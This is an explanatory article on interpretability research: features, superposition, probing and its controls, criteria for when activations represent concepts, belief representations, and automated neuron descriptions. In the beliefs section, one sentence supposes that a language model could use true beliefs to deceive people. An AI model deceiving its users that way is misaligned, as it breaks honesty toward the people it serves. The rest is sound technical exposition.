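# What makes a neural network's representation of a concept interpretable, and how linear and structured encodings differ

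## Activations, features and directions

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the training procedure and the general shape of the function, but nobody chooses what the trained network computes between input and output. These intermediate results are long lists of unlabelled numbers, and interpretability is the study of what they mean. Researchers in this field often claim that a certain pattern in the numbers stands for a certain concept, such as a weekday, a colour or a refusal to answer.

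### From input to activation

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, applies a fixed rule to it and passes the resulting list on. The list that a layer produces for one input is an activation. An activation with d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, so researchers describe activations using distances, angles and directions.

Most current research concerns the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries one running activation for each token position, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the stream as a shared channel. Each component reads from it, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream equals the starting activation plus everything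 the components have added so far. Attention components move information between positions. The other kind of component, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. In its simplest form it adds

W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

to the stream, where h is the current activation, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, b₁ and b₂ are fixed offsets, and σ is a simple non-linear function that acts on each number by itself. The original transformer used ReLU for σ, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

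A neuron is one of the units between the two matrices. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, and one neuron's row of W₁ is (0.6, 0.8), with an offset of −0.5. When the stream holds (2, 1), the neuron computes 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. When the stream holds (−1, 0), the sum is −1.1, which ReLU turns into zero. The neuron then adds its activation times one fixed vector, its column of W₂, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*).

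### Why some layers favour the neuron axes

A point's coordinates depend on the axes used to measure it. The choice of axes affects the network's computation for some activations but not for others. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The axes therefore matter inside an MLP, because ReLU acts on each one separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis and usually reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind. A privileged basis creates some pressure for concepts to line up with single neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

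Nothing in the design of the residual stream gives it such axes. Components read from it and write to it through full weight matrices, so one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to compensate. The numbers in the stream would change, but the network would still compute the same function. We therefore have no reason to expect any single number in the stream, such as the third, to mean anything on its own.

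In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in the language model Llama 3.1 8B that would preserve its choice between singular and plural verbs when every other unit was held at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were neurons, which sit just before W₂, than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output, just after it. They suggest this is because the neurons form a privileged basis, whereas W₂, an ordinary matrix, spreads each neuron's contribution over many output coordinates.

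Trained networks complicate this picture of the residual stream. In large transformers, a few of its coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found such outliers in a model with 200 million weights, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 among its 1,280 coordinates. They ruled out the network's normalisation step as the cause and made a strong case against rounding errors. The remaining candidate was the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the weights to reduce error. Adam, a popular optimizer, scales the change to each weight using that weight's past gradients, so its updates depend on the choice of axes, unlike those of plain gradient descent.

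Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-weight model twice, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. They measured outliers by excess kurtosis, which is zero when no axis stands out. It rose past 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under gradient descent. The model is tiny by current standards, but the mathematics does not depend on size. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, started with two transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. The two stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. The claim that the residual stream has no privileged basis is therefore true of the architecture but only roughly true of the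 networks people train.

### What researchers mean by "feature"

A concept belongs to the world or to the input. Barez and colleagues define it as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and they allow for concepts that no human has named. A feature is the concept's counterpart inside the network, but researchers' use of the word varies considerably. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues on causal claims in interpretability, lists four meanings researchers have given it.

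The oldest approach treats single neurons as the units that represent features. Vision models contain neurons that become active when a curve of a certain orientation appears in the image, and it is natural to call the curve the feature and say that the neuron represents it. Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One in an early image model was active for both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

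A feature can also be a direction, a fixed vector v such that the product v·a rises and falls with some property as the activation a changes. When v has length one, this product is called the projection and measures how far a extends along v. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the activations that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if gender had its own direction. A neuron is the special case of a direction that runs along an axis. The linear representation hypothesis is that networks encode concepts as directions in general, with each activation a sum of directions.

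According to Joshi and colleagues, "feature" now most often means a dictionary element, one of a long list of vectors that a second model, a sparse autoencoder, has learned to add up into activations. A dictionary element is also a direction, but which directions are in the list depends on how researchers trained the autoencoder. In studies of circuits, a feature is a node in a small part of the network that produces some behaviour. Researchers call the node a feature because of its effect on the output, regardless of its geometry.

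All of these often rest on a stronger idea, that features are the basic variables in the program the network runs. But more than one program can fit the same network. Suppose a layer distinguishes large dogs, small dogs, large cats and small cats. We can describe it with two variables, size and species, or with four, one for each kind of animal. Both descriptions predict the same outputs for all four animals, so we can't use those outputs to decide between them.

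Features are also hard to define formally. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. If any function of the input counts as a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. If only properties that humans understand count, the definition excludes any chemical property that a protein-folding model has learned but chemists don't yet understand. Elhage and colleagues tentatively defined a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this is slightly circular.

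Two recent definitions disagree about whether a feature must have a meaning. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the concept shows up in behaviour. Joshi and colleagues define it as a subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional flat set through the origin) and treat whether it means anything as a separate question that needs its own evidence. Calling something a feature is therefore an empirical claim only under the first definition, where it is a strong one, so papers that use the same word can be asserting very different things. In its broadest sense, a feature is any unit into which researchers decompose activations, whether a direction, a subspace or a curved set.

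### Superposition, with three features in two dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. There are plenty of these, because their number grows exponentially with d. However, reading one feature also picks up a little of the others, which is called interference.

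The smallest interesting case fits on a sheet of paper. Put three features in a plane, with directions of length one at 0, 120 and 240 degrees:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. To read a feature back, take the product of the activation with that feature's vector. The product of any two different vectors here is cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0), and the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The last two are pure interference. A ReLU sets both to zero, and the result is exactly right. With more than one feature active, it no longer is:

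| Strengths of the three features | Readings | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two features are active at full strength, each is read at half strength. A weak feature active alongside a strong one disappears. When all three are active, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for an input with no features, so no later layer could recover them.

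Superposition helps when features are sparse, meaning rarely active. Suppose each feature is either absent or at strength 1, independently of the others. An alternative to the triangle is to give two features an axis each and drop the third. If each feature is present 5% of the time, the triangle's average squared error is about 0.004, against 0.05 for the alternative. If each is present half the time, the triangle does slightly worse, with an error of 0.56 against 0.50.

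Elhage and colleagues showed that a network can learn such arrangements in training. Their toy network compresses a list of features x into fewer dimensions and reconstructs it as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where the columns of W are the feature directions and b is a list of offsets. They gave it five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. For three equally important and equally sparse features in a plane, the best arrangement is the equilateral triangle above. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a slightly negative offset lets it remove small positive interference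 too.

Nobody disputes that this happens in toy networks, but researchers disagree about how much it explains polysemantic neurons in real ones. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the wrong explanation for the early vision model that made the idea famous.

### Four tools

If concepts don't correspond to individual neurons, researchers need other ways to find them. One way is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a concept from activations. To look for "Tuesday", researchers collect activations from many sentences, label each by whether the sentence is about a Tuesday, and fit a classifier. A linear probe learns a single direction and a threshold.

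A researcher intervenes on a network by changing an activation while the network is running and observing the effect on the output. The researcher can set a neuron to zero or to its average value, or replace a whole activation with one from a different input. Unlike probes, which only read activations, interventions test whether the rest of the network uses what was changed.

Steering is an intervention in which a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the activation to push the output towards a chosen concept, or subtracts it to push the output away. The direction can come from a probe, or simply from the average activation on one set of texts minus the average on another.

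A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It has an encoder, which turns an activation h into a much longer list of coefficients z, and a decoder, which multiplies each coefficient by a learned vector and adds up the results to give an approximation Dz of h. Training minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

averaged over a large body of text. The first term punishes poor reconstruction. The second punishes the total size of the coefficients, which drives most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance. On the triangle one can see why this might work. A dictionary made of the two ordinary axes and their opposites can reproduce every activation perfectly, but the point w₂ then costs 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37 in coefficients. A dictionary made of w₁, w₂ and w₃ reproduces it at a cost of 1. If activations really are sparse sums of directions, the penalty favours the right ones. If they are something else, the autoencoder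 will still return a dictionary.

These tools can give different descriptions of the same concept. Suppose four researchers study how a language model represents the days of the week. The first trains a probe and finds a direction that separates Tuesday from the other days. The second trains a sparse autoencoder and gets seven dictionary elements, one for each day. The third plots the activations and finds the days arranged in a circle in calendar order. The fourth finds a handful of neurons that are active on weekends. All four can have correct measurements, but it is much harder to settle which of these objects, if any, should count as an interpretable representation of the day of the week, and by what test.

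## When an activation pattern represents a concept

Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Explanations of a network's behaviour need a stricter sense of the word. Saying that a network made an error because it mistook a noun for a verb implies that the output would have been different if the network had represented the word differently. Philosophers of cognitive science have long debated what an internal state must do to support explanations like this. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three widely accepted conditions into tests for language models.

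### Harding's three criteria

Harding divides the network at some layer. The part below it turns an input s into an activation h(s), and the part above it turns h(s) into an output. The network performs a task D, which is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Z is a property of the inputs, such as a word's part of speech, and h(D) is the pattern of activations that all the inputs in D produce. The pattern represents Z if it meets three criteria:

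- Information: h(D) bears information about Z.
- Use: the system uses the information that h(D) bears about Z to perform D.
- Misrepresentation: for an input s in D, h(s) could at least in principle misrepresent Z.

Information about a property is in the whole pattern of activations. A single activation is like a single message in an unknown code, because we can learn nothing from it until we know how activations vary with the property.

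The test for information is a successful probe, one whose average loss on new inputs stays below a chosen threshold. The loss for one input is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gives to the right label. A low loss is evidence of information because the mutual information between property and activation is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about the property beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation. No probe's expected loss can be lower than H(Z | h). Suppose the seven weekdays are equally likely, so that H(Z) is log₂ 7, or about 2.81 bits. A probe with an expected loss of 0.4 bits then guarantees that the activations carry at least 2.41 bits about the weekday.

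To test whether a system uses the information it encodes about a property Z, a researcher applies what Harding calls an ablate intervention. The intervention must make probes for Z less certain while barely changing the predictions of probes for all other properties. If the system's output then gets worse in an expected way, the system uses the information. Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about grammatical number changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using it. If the model instead switches to 99% "was" and 1% "were", its output may be worse, but the intervention has disturbed something other than number.

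The test uses probes as stand-ins for the upper layers because nobody knows how those layers read the property. Harding counts only probes that are plausible stand-ins, and suggests that they should be linear and no larger than necessary, though evidence about a particular network can override either constraint.

To test for misrepresentation, the researcher applies a correct intervention, which moves the probes' predictions towards the true label and again leaves other properties unchanged. If the output improves in an expected way, the original activation misrepresented the input. Harding imagines that BERT, an early transformer, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, pushing the activation towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence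 as grammatical.

No experiment can satisfy these definitions completely, since nobody can train every plausible probe or check every other property. Iterative null-space projection, a popular method of removing information, trains a linear probe, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats this until linear probes can no longer recover the property. Non-linear probes can still recover it. The deletion can also harm other properties, as the triangle of features w₁, w₂ and w₃ illustrates. If only the second feature is active, deleting the direction w₁ turns (−0.5, 0.87) into (0, 0.87), and the reading of the second feature falls from 1 to 0.75. Harding therefore treats evidence for a representation as a matter of degree, and the criteria as building blocks of a theory rather than necessary and sufficient conditions.

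### Information, usefulness, format and use

A system can contain information that its other parts cannot read, or that they can read but ignore. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish four aspects of an internal state in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The state carries information if it depends statistically on something in the world. The information is useful if it bears on the system's goals. It is in a usable format if later parts of the system could process it, which researchers usually test with a linear decoder. The system uses the state if the state has a causal effect on later processing or behaviour.

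From these aspects they build three levels at which researchers talk about representations:

- Level 1, representations as information: any state that carries information about something represents it.
- Level 2, representations as usable: the system could use the information, because it bears on the system's goals and has a suitable format. Some studies check only one of the two.
- Level 3, representations as used: the state makes a causal difference to what the system does.

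Baker and colleagues do not consider any level better than the others, since each suits different research questions. In an informal poll at a 2024 conference, some researchers placed their own thinking at a higher level than their published claims, and none placed it at a lower one.

A claim that a pattern represents a concept can hold at one level and fail at another. The output of the retina carries information about which object is in view, so it represents object identity at Level 1. A linear decoder cannot extract that identity, so the output usually does not qualify at Level 2. The result depends on the choice of decoder, because the brain's visual system can extract the identity. Harding's test for use also depends on this choice. The test cannot begin if only linear probes can stand in for the later stages, because none of them succeeds, but the retina would probably pass if the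 stand-ins could be as powerful as the visual system.

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) points out that an encrypted document has exactly as much mutual information with the document's topic as the plain text has. But only a reader with the key can use that information. If a network carried an encrypted copy through its layers and could not decrypt it, the copy would represent the topic only at Level 1.

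Whether decodable information is useful depends on the task. A rat in a maze may have easily decodable information about the texture of the walls. This doesn't help it find its way to food, but it would be useful if the rat could climb out.

Information can also be decodable without being used. A linear decoder can recover objects' pose from the intermediate layers of image classifiers trained only to name the objects, but this doesn't show whether the classifiers use the pose. Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study a monkey judging the overall direction of a field of moving dots. Several parts of the nervous system may carry information about the direction, but researchers say the brain area MT represents it partly because interventions there change the monkey's decisions. At Level 3, a state that doesn't affect the decision doesn't represent the direction, even if the direction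 is easy to decode from it.

The way a network uses an activation pattern does not always determine which concept the pattern represents. Biologists have known for decades that a region of the frog's brain responds to small moving spots and triggers the capture of prey, but they still disagree about whether its activity represents "frog food" or "small moving object". Strictly requiring that a pattern be used before it counts as a representation also excludes states that will matter later, such as the memory of a foreign phrase that someone has learned by its sound and does not yet understand.

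### Why probe accuracy proves little

Researchers usually use probes to show that an activation contains information in a usable format, but high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence of this. An activation often preserves nearly everything about the input, so a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn almost any task from it. The researcher may then credit the network with computation that the probe performs.

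Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do by memorising. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the first-layer activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo could not have learned these tags, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

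| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large MLP was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and 21.6 points more accurate on the random one. Its accuracy of 97.3% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because individual words are easier to identify there.

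Control tasks also have faults. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language. In real text "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control tag never changes, so the ideal control probe is a pure memoriser. A probe that scores poorly on the control task is bad at memorising, but it might still be good at learning grammar. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompting-based probe that had looked the most selective in other tests. It scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one, so by Hewitt and Liang's measure it would have been the least selective. The paper questions whether a probe's success on a control task comes from the probe alone, since the activations may contribute too.

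Researchers still use this basic idea, designing controls for whichever shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from earlier positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect discrimination, their average lead was 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and slightly larger, 0.284, in Llama 3.1 8B.

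Another approach is to penalize the probe's complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels and the probe that predicts them.

Conditional probing measures what an activation adds to a baseline, such as the identity of the word. Suppose 90 of every 100 words have only one possible part of speech, and the other 10 are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. A probe that sees only the word's identity is right 95 times. Now take a layer that encodes the part of speech of the 10 ambiguous words and nothing about the rest. A probe on this layer alone does far worse than 95, so a direct comparison makes the layer look uninformative. A probe that sees both is right every time. Hewitt and colleagues therefore join the baseline B to the activation φ(X) for one probe, join B to a list of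 zeros for another, and subtract the second probe's performance from the first's:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

In this example the difference is 5 points.

When log-probability is the measure of performance, the formula estimates usable information. Ordinary mutual information allows unlimited work in decoding, which is why encryption leaves it unchanged. Usable information restricts the decoder to a chosen family V of functions, such as linear ones. The uncertainty about a property Y that remains after observing R becomes

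H_V(Y | R) = inf E[−log f[R](Y)]

where the infimum runs over all f in V. This is the lowest average loss that decoders in V can approach. A network can never increase the mutual information between its input and a property, but it can increase the usable information by reformatting the input. The choice of V is a hypothesis about the format, so this is a measure of representation at Level 2.

Conditional probing found a smaller loss of part-of-speech information between ELMo's two layers than the direct comparison did. In the direct comparison, the first layer gave 0.20 bits more about part of speech than the word embeddings did, and the second layer gave only 0.16 bits more. The conditional figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss was of information the word embeddings already provided. In RoBERTa, a transformer with 12 layers above its embeddings, part-of-speech information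 not available in the embeddings also lasted into much deeper layers than the direct comparison suggested.

None of these refinements tests for use, which still takes an intervention.

### The dispute over misrepresentation

Information alone cannot explain mistakes. Suppose a brain area responds in the same way to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. At Level 1, its activity correctly indicates that a face or an outlet is present. To call the response to the outlet a mistake, we need a further assumption, such as that the area's task is to find people. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes, the philosopher Fred Dretske's notion of information makes this problem explicit, because it allows a state to carry the information that something is true only if it is true.

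Harding requires that misrepresentation be possible because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes, usually to correct the failures. The criteria refer to a task because the task determines which outputs count as failures. Specifying the task also lets Harding set aside the symbol grounding problem, the question of whether a language model's internal states can be about the world independently of human interpretation.

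In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt the three criteria and hold that "to be able to represent, you must be able to misrepresent". Their test patches information about a property into the activation for an input that lacks the property, and checks whether the model becomes predictably more likely to treat the input as having it. This is easier than Harding's test, which requires explaining a mistake the model already makes, but it adds little to a good test for use.

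Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects both the misrepresentation criterion and the reference to a task. Someone who reads a map of Toronto in the normal way will reliably arrive, while someone who lines up the same map with north pointing south will reliably get lost. The map is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. A map that is wrong about everything except the highways will also work well for a driver who stays on them. Harding could reply that this map is accurate relative to the task of highway driving. Yetman rejects this reply because having a map of Toronto should explain the ability to get from any point in the city to any other, and a representation tied to one task explains only success at that task.

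Yetman instead proposes that an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: the state carries information about the feature, the system can use this information, using it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a mechanistic role in that behaviour. Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient but stays neutral on whether they are necessary. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the conditions don't disrupt it. Robustness helps to distinguish a system with representations from a look-up table, which can only return stored answers. Yetman's example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained on transcripts of Othello games. After training on data that left out a quarter of the game tree, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

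The map examples show that inaccuracy isn't enough to explain failure. Harding's criterion is weaker, requiring only that error be possible, and the outlet case suggests why some standard of error is necessary. Behaviour towards faces and behaviour towards faces-or-outlets can be equally robust, so Yetman's conditions don't determine which reading is correct without something like a task. The objection to task-relativity is more persuasive. A researcher who tests one task and concludes that the model "represents grammatical number" has claimed more than Harding's criteria support. The remedy is to repeat the interventions on other tasks that depend on number.

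### Beliefs as a stricter case

A language model might also represent whether sentences are true, and use this in deciding what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what such a representation would need for us to call it a belief. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
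- Coherence: they are logically or probabilistically consistent, stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to combinations such as "A and B".
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard corresponds to Harding's information criterion, and their use standard corresponds to Harding's use criterion. Their coherence and uniformity standards have no counterpart in Harding's account. They consider a separate misrepresentation criterion redundant, because anything that marks sentences as true can also mark false sentences as true. Yetman regards Herrmann and Levinstein's standards as conditions on one subtype of representation.

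A probe's accuracy alone does not show that an activation pattern represents a concept. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true statements from false ones, but their data contained no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about chance level. The probes had relied on something that merely coincided with truth in the original data.

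Burns and colleagues had searched for coherent answers instead, which doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. That method proved fragile too, because many other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", are roughly as coherent as truth.

It is harder to show that a model uses a representation when it encodes a belief than when it encodes grammar. If we change a noun from singular to plural inside the model, we know which verb form should follow. The effect of changing a belief depends on what else the model is doing, since true beliefs can help it deceive people as well as inform them. Marks and Tegmark tested a narrow case by asking a model whether statements were true and altering its activations along a supposed truth direction. If such changes systematically make the answers worse, that is evidence that the model uses the direction, at least for this kind of question.

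They also found that the direction of truth seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities, which is weak evidence against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track truth differently for every subject and still use those representations to guide its output reliably, but people would have no systematic way to find or read them.

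## When a person can understand what a representation encodes

The tests for representation check whether a network encodes a concept that someone has already named, such as grammatical number. Researchers often have to start instead from a unit, which may be a neuron, a direction or a dictionary element, and try to find out what it encodes. A network can use a unit reliably even if nobody can say what the unit stands for, so being understandable to people is a separate criterion. A representation meets it if a person can describe what the unit encodes and use the description to predict something.

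Researchers measure this in four main ways, which can disagree about the same unit:

- Single meaning: everything that activates the unit belongs to one concept.
- Short description: a phrase or a sentence covers the unit's behaviour without a list of exceptions.
- Predicted activity: someone who has only the description can tell when the unit will be active on new inputs.
- Effect: the description says what the unit does to the network's output.

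Whether a neuron passes the single-meaning test depends on how people count concepts. A neuron that is active for greyhounds and poodles has one meaning if "dog" is a concept and two if each breed is. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, adds that responses that look unrelated may share a regularity we can see only once we know what the network does with them. *NeuronScope* (2026) allows a neuron several meanings by sorting the texts that activate it into clusters and having language models describe each cluster separately. One neuron's texts included a cluster about causation and another about the use of prepositions.

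### Detection and simulation scores

A large model has too many units for people to check by hand, so researchers usually have language models write and test descriptions of the units. One model, the explainer, reads texts that strongly activate a unit and writes a description. A second model, the judge, receives the description but not the activations.

In a detection test, the judge also receives a set of new texts and has to say which ones activate the unit. The score is the share of correct answers. If half the texts activate the unit, guessing scores 50% on average.

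The score depends heavily on the inactive texts. Suppose a neuron is active only on "Tuesday", but the explainer says it responds to any day of the week. If the inactive texts are random passages, few of them mention a weekday, and the judge is nearly always right. If they all mention Monday or Friday, the judge answers "active" every time and is right half the time. A description that is much too broad can therefore still score well against random text.

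A simulation test asks for more detail. The judge goes through a text token by token and predicts how active the unit will be on each one. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), an OpenAI project, the score was based on the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Here is an invented example for a neuron that responds to "Tuesday" and weakly to the word after it:

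| | shops | close | on | Tuesday | night | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 2 | |
| Predicted from "Tuesday" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Predicted from "days and times of day" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.79 |

Neither test measures the unit's effect on the output. A description could predict a neuron's activity perfectly even if no later layer responds to that activity. High average scores also don't show that the network has learned anything. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders fitted to networks with random weights often score about as well as those fitted to trained networks.

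### Explanations as compression

A list of every text that activates a unit is always an accurate description of that unit, but nobody would learn much from it. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) make brevity part of the criterion for a good explanation. They treat an explanation as a message from which a receiver has to reconstruct the network's activations. If two explanations let the receiver reconstruct the activations equally accurately, the better one takes fewer bits to send.

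This differs from preferring the sparsest explanation. Suppose sender and receiver share a dictionary of 1,000 elements, and rebuilding an activation takes 20 of them. Naming one element takes about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. If its strength takes another 8 bits, the message is about 20 × 18 = 360 bits. A dictionary of a million elements might reach the same accuracy with 15, but naming each one takes about 20 bits, so the message grows to 15 × 28 = 420 bits. The second explanation is sparser but longer. In the extreme case, a dictionary has a separate element for every activation, so each message names just one element, but the dictionary merely stores a copy of the data.

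Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. By their measure, dictionary elements for substantial line segments were better than elements for whole digits or tiny fragments. They also require that a person can understand each element separately and then add up the results. Otherwise, an element's meaning could depend on which others are active, and a short message might still be hard to understand.

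A message can be short in bits, however, and still be unreadable to a person, like a compressed computer file. One remedy is to require that the message be ordinary text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together, one to turn an activation into a written description and the other to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. It does not explicitly reward text that is understandable or true, yet the descriptions read as plausible interpretations and became more informative as training went on. For instance, they included users' occupations when the context revealed them.

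Accurate reconstruction shows that the text as a whole carries information about the activation, but individual statements in the text can still be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other interpretability methods to check the cases they reported.

### Understandable does not mean linear

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about the format in which a network stores concepts. It can be true without people being able to describe what the network stores, and the reverse is also possible. The two are easy to confuse because most of the units that researchers have managed to name are directions.

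A representation can be understandable without being linear. Suppose a network uses two dimensions to record whether two people in a story are on the same side, with allies at (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and opponents at (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The people are allies exactly when the two numbers have the same sign, and this rule describes the code completely. But no direction encodes the concept. Along any direction (a, b), allies project to a + b and −(a + b), and opponents to a − b and −(a − b). Both pairs are centred on zero, so no threshold separates them.

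Conversely, a representation can be fully linear but hard to understand. Suppose a network tests whether a long number is divisible by seven by reading the digits from left to right and storing the current remainder as the distance along one direction. The inputs that activate this direction most strongly include 6, 13 and 748, and a person who sees only this list will probably find nothing in common. The direction makes sense only to someone who knows the procedure that uses it. In other cases, nobody may have the necessary concept. For example, a protein-folding model may have learned chemistry that no person knows.

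A search for understandable directions may therefore fail because the network doesn't store its concepts as directions, or because it stores them as directions that people can't describe. It is hard to tell these cases apart with current methods. A successful search is also limited evidence, because finding many understandable directions doesn't show that everything in the network is stored this way.

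A neuron is itself a direction, so everyone in the recent dispute over neurons can accept that networks use directions. They disagree mostly about whether people can understand the particular directions that correspond to individual neurons in the MLP layers.

### Cammarata's argument for neurons

The evidence that single neurons are hard to interpret used to look strong. In 2013, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* recounts, Szegedy and colleagues found that single neurons in vision models seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. In 2023, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gave the median neuron in a small one-layer language model 0 points out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The OpenAI project of the same year counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Many researchers concluded that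 superposition had mixed unrelated concepts together and that separating the concepts would require a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder.

In October 2026 Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its main examples. The most famous was the cat-and-car neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model. Cammarata says the neuron was detecting a V shape common to cats and cars, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. If this is right, the neuron should also respond to V shapes on other objects, which no one would expect from the label "cats and cars".

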